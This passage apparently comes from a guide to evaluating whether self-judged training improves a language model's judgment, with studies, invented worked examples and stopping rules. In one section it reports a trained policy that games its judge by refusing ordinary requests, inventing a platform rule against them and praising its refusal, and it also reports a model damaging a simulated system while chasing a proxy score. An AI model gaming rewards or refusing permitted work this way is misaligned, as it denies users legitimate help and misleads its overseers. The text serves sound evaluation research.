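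Practice on checkable tasks should help most with the skills that are also needed to judge tasks without checkable answers. A critic that has learned to notice contradictions in proofs may also notice them in a research plan. But proofs contain no evidence about which of two consistent plans will interest other scientists, or what a grieving colleague wants to read. On those questions, a developer should assume that the critic has not improved until readers' choices show otherwise.

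### Whether the environment has to choose

Some researchers think that none of these compromises is enough. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, argue that a model training on its own outputs has no internal way to tell good data from bad. They say that whatever selects the data must be external to the model, depend on the consequences of the model's actions, and be hard for the model to manipulate. They reject using a second model as a checker because they think such pairs drift into tacit cooperation.

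In one experiment, a model with seven billion parameters wrote programs to free up storage space on a simulated computer network. It was trained only on attempts that gained space, and neither its reasoning nor its code was graded. In separate test runs of one version, the average gain rose from 5.2 to 18.1 gigabytes after the first round of training and reached 25.6 after twelve.

Dodgson and colleagues say that this design makes it impossible to optimise a proxy, but free space is itself a proxy for anything else a user might want. Some simulations ended because the model had made the system unusable, and the measure counts that damage only if it reduces free space. An environment the model does not control can prevent it from faking a result, but people still have to choose which result to reward.

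The second requirement also seems too strict, because training on the outcomes of past elections improves a model's forecasting even though those outcomes do not depend on its forecasts. The first two requirements are also not enough. The typhoid ward met both but still misled the physician because it lacked the third, resistance to manipulation.

The strongest objection to the position of Dodgson and colleagues is that people preferred the stories of two models trained on self-generated verdicts, even though no environment tested those stories. A model can therefore improve without consequences to learn from if it already recognises better work than it usually produces. Both methods used some outside information, but neither experiment tested whether the method could correct a preference that the model and its judge both got wrong. The "at most" experiment supports Dodgson and colleagues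 on that point, since the model kept misreading the phrase in every round in which it supplied its own answer key.

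## Deciding whether judgment improved

Someone handed a finished run usually gets a trained model and a chart of a rising score. To find out whether the model's judgment improved, they also need the starting model, because the main tests compare the two:

1. Read a random sample of outputs from both models.
2. Measure how often each model, acting as judge, agrees with itself.
3. Compare both models' verdicts with those of a blind human panel, on pairs that neither model wrote.
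4. Ask readers to compare the two models' own writing.
5. Break each result down by kind of prompt.
6. Repeat the training with other random seeds and with random rewards, if the question is whether the method works and not only whether this model is good.

### Testing the writer and the judge separately

A model can learn to write better letters without getting better at choosing between them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* measures the difference between writing and judging. In one model family, training lowered the stories' per-token surprisal, as measured by an outside model, by about 24%. But when trained judges were asked which of two stories was better, no judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, on the best estimate. The data don't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

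The judging test needs pairs from another source because a model's own drafts change during training. If the new drafts differ more obviously in quality, the judge's accuracy will rise even if its judgment has not improved. *J-Zero* avoids this problem by also testing its judge on RM-Bench, a benchmark unrelated to the training pairs, and the judge improved there. This shows that training in such a loop can help a judge, though a benchmark's labels may not match the choices of bereaved readers.

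Before comparing judges, a developer should check that each one can do the task. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* paired intact stories with copies whose words were in random order. To pass, a judge had to choose the intact story at least 80% of the time, a threshold set in advance. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, one trained judge chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. The check should therefore use the exact instruction the judge will follow.

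### Agreement with people and agreement with itself

Motwani and colleagues used a blind panel of three annotators for stories, which is a good design to follow. In a test of judging, the annotators should also not know what either judge chose.

The first step is to calculate how often the readers agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. When raters are that consistent, a judge that often disagrees with them is probably wrong. Readers of condolence letters will agree less. If readers split in the same proportion on every pair and any two of them agree 70% of the time, a judge that always sided with the majority would match a single reader about 82% of the time, which is the highest score possible. If two readers agree only 56% of the time, the highest possible score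 falls to about 67%, so a judge that already scores 66% can gain only about one percentage point.

The second figure is the judge's agreement with itself, which a developer can measure by repeating each comparison in both orders. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats this consistency as separate from agreement with people, and the two can differ widely. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model marked passages in AI-generated stories and sorted them into categories. The passages it marked in Hausa stories matched from run to run at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they matched people's annotations at 0.08 under strict scoring and 0.46 under the most lenient. The people agreed with each other less than the model agreed with itself, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences between annotators.

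Consistency is also easy to produce. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the untrained model's choice changed with the order of the options on 14.3% of ambiguous moral dilemmas. Self-judged training reduced this to 6.6%, while putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced it to 2.1%. The trained model's accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

The same model became less consistent when it compared arguments. It gave no stable verdict on 33.5% of 15,000 pairs before training and 47.3% after, either because its choice changed with the order of the arguments or because it declared a tie. Its agreement with people held at 82%, but that figure covers only pairs on which both versions gave a stable verdict. If each pair without a stable verdict counts as half right, the untrained judge was right on about 69% of all pairs. The trained judge was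 right on at most about 67%, assuming it was no more accurate on its other stable verdicts than on the shared ones. A developer should therefore report how many pairs get no stable verdict and measure consistency on the task that matters.

A calibrated judge's confidence matches how often readers agree with it, so the judge should be less confident about pairs that divide readers. In the same study, the untrained judge's stable verdicts matched people's choices 93.3% of the time on pairs where people's preferences were strongest, but only 55.0% of the time on pairs where people were nearly tied. A judge that becomes equally confident about both kinds of pair has lost useful information, even if its verdicts stay the same.

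### Losses behind a steady average

A model's average score can stay the same while the model gets much worse at one kind of task. The table illustrates this with invented figures for the share of letters that readers found acceptable across 100 prompts.

| Occasion | Prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of an elderly parent | 60 | 70% | 85% |
| Death of a child | 20 | 60% | 15% |
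| Death after a family quarrel | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| All | 100 | 56% | 56% |

The figures Gupta and Joshi cite, 21.6% of problems lost and 0.7% learned, come from *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* by Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), who followed each problem separately. In the pooled results for the three models and two mathematics benchmarks, 44.5% of the problems were already reliably solved and stayed that way.

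"Lost" and "learned" are loose terms for what the study counted. A problem counted as degraded if its share of right answers started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points, but as learned only if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%. A fall from 75% to 50% counts and a rise from 20% to 100% does not, so the ratio of 31 to 1 overstates the imbalance.

The pooled figure also hides differences between models. On one set of 500 problems, 53.8% degraded for a small Llama model, 13.8% for a mid-sized Qwen model and 0.8% for a newer Qwen model. The Llama model's degraded problems lost 63 points on average, which alone should have lowered its overall accuracy by about 34 points. Yet the paper reports that its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two measurements cannot describe the same outputs, and they may come from different checkpoints. The study is therefore stronger evidence that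 many problems got worse than it is that average accuracy concealed the decline.

Breaking results down by topic will miss some losses caused by correcting a mistake. Contrast items, which are cases related to a corrected belief where the old belief gave the right answer, can reveal these losses. If a developer has taught a judge that longer letters are not always better, the contrast items are pairs where readers prefer the longer letter. Suppose that before the correction, the judge from the check with 1,000 pairs was right on 230 of 380 pairs where readers chose the shorter letter and 350 of 380 where they chose the longer one. After the correction, it is right on 310 and 270. Its total is 580 of 760 both times, but it now favors shorter letters instead of longer ones.

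Chauhan and colleagues found such a loss when a new rule replaced the planted misreading of "at most". On 50 contrast items, their model's right answers fell from 37 to 23 over six rounds. They also found that a mistake can become rarer without right answers becoming more common. In two control runs with no exercises on the phrase, the model misread it less often but mostly made other errors instead. The score to report is the share of right answers on both kinds of item.

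### When the evaluating model is fooled too

A developer who distrusts the judge used in training may use a stronger model to grade the result. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained policies with rewards from the smaller judges and used the reference judge to evaluate those policies on new prompts.

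When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the rewards they gave rose to nearly the maximum while the reference judge's scores eventually fell, which exposed the problem. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, both sets of scores rose, and the training appeared to have worked.

But the outputs showed that a Llama model with eight billion parameters had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade what the user had asked for, and add a note praising the refusal. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy in over 100 outputs that they read. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to warn against this strategy, but the judge still gave these outputs high scores.

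The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares answers in pairs. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against a baseline model, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's other hard prompts, it scored 39.1%. Policies trained from two Qwen models did not do as well, so the result depends on the model. These judges date from 2025. Newer ones may detect this trick, but training can produce others.

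A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict whether policies would learn to exploit it. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Rubrics raised the larger judge's agreement to 0.90, but policies still learned to exploit that judge.

Reading 20 random outputs would have exposed these refusals in minutes. Catching more convincing mistakes requires a check that doesn't depend on how an answer looks, such as problems with a hidden answer key or, for letters, a panel of readers.

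### Luck, random rewards and lost variety

One good training run may be reason enough to use the resulting model, but it is weak evidence that the method will work again. Results can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten runs collapsed when only the seed differed. At that rate, a developer who tries the method once has an even chance of seeing no problem, and one who tries it three times still has one chance in eight. Two of the main runs by Chauhan and colleagues also differed only in their seed, and after three rounds 58% of answers were right in one and 28% in the other.

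To measure how much of a gain came from the verdicts, the developer can repeat the training with the same prompts and settings but pick the winner of each pair by coin toss. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards improved one Qwen model by 21.4 points on a mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Nearly three-quarters of the gain from true rewards therefore required no information about which answers were right. Random rewards helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. Beating the random run shows only that the verdicts had an effect, since a judge that always picks the longer letter would also change the model in a way that coin tosses do not.

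Variety needs a separate test. Motwani and colleagues used entropy, but Gupta and Joshi advise against treating high entropy as a sign of health. A model that mixes in random words also has high entropy. A better test is to have readers compare the best of several draft letters from each model. If the typical letter has improved but the best one has got worse, training has removed some of the good letters along with the bad ones.

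### When to stop and where to return

The developer should write down the stopping rules before the run, because after weeks of training it is tempting to explain away a bad result. A workable set for the letters would be:

- Save a checkpoint every round, and ask readers to compare its letters with the starting model's.
- Stop if the readers' preference for the new letters fails to rise at two checks in a row.
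- Stop if the results for any one kind of prompt fall by more than ten points, and confirm the fall with new readers.
- Return to the last checkpoint that passed every test, even if a later one has a higher score from a model grader.

The timing of failures varies too much for a fixed number of steps to be a reliable stopping point. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, overall quality peaked near step 100. The scores of policies that fooled the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. A sudden rise in a model grader's score is therefore a reason to stop and read the outputs.

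Lin and colleagues propose a warning sign, the flip rate, that needs no answer key, unlike the Model Collapse Step. It is the share of problems whose majority answer changed since the previous step. The rate rose while no answer dominated and dropped once one did, before accuracy visibly fell. In the Llama runs, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it dropped. Their method reduces or skips updates on problems that look at risk, which cut the share that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. A developer training a judge of letters could track how many of its verdicts on a fixed set of pairs change between checkpoints. A sharp drop means that the judge's verdicts have settled, whether or not they are right, so the next reader check should happen soon.

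Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also makes judgment appear to improve more than it did. If ten checkpoints all agree with readers 66% of the time, and the developer tests each on a different 500 pairs, the best will score about 69% by luck. The developer should choose the checkpoint with one set of pairs and report its score on another.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer receives the results below from a finished run. All the numbers are invented. The judging results come from 1,000 pairs of letters that neither model wrote, with one reader's choice for each pair.

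| Measure | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that agree with readers | 66% | 64% |
| Repeated verdicts that agree with each other | 80% | 93% |
| Win rate of the trained model's letters over the starting model's, by a model grader | – | 70% |

The two-point fall may be due to chance. If 110 verdicts went from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, the true change probably lies between a loss of five points and a gain of one. A substantial improvement is therefore unlikely.

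The rise in self-agreement makes the result look worse. Suppose the judge gives its usual verdict on any pair with probability $p$, and its usual verdict matches the reader's choice on a share $u$ of the pairs. Its self-agreement $s$ and its agreement with readers $a$ are then:

$$s = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad a = u\,p + (1-u)(1-p)$$

Self-agreement of 80% gives a $p$ of 0.89, and 93% gives 0.96. Solving for $u$ shows that the judge's usual verdict was right on 71% of pairs before training and 65% after, so its verdicts got worse even as they became more consistent. If the judge had only become more consistent, its agreement with readers should have risen to 69%.

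This calculation assumes that the judge was equally inconsistent on every pair. If its verdicts varied only on pairs where its usual verdict was no better than chance, greater consistency would not have changed its agreement with readers. The developer can avoid the assumption by taking the majority of ten verdicts per pair from each model and comparing those majorities with the readers' choices. The evidence so far suggests that the judge's verdicts have become more consistent but not more accurate.

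The 70% win rate measures the quality of the letters rather than the model's judgment, and it comes from a model that may share the judge's tastes. Human readers should compare 200 pairs of old and new letters, which would cost between $200 and a little over $2,000 at Lambert's prices. If they also prefer the new letters about 70% of the time, the developer can keep the trained model as a writer and use the starting model as the judge for any further round. If they are evenly split, the developer has no reason to keep the trained model.

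The verdict on judging could still be reversed if the trained model improved on pairs where readers clearly agree and got worse only where they don't. Suppose several more readers look at each pair, and nearly all of them agree on 400 of the 1,000. On those pairs, the starting model was right 320 times and the trained model 360 times. On the other 600, the number of correct judgments fell from 340 to 280, about what guessing would give. A developer who splits the data often enough will find some group that improved, so this pattern should count only if it appears again on new pairs.
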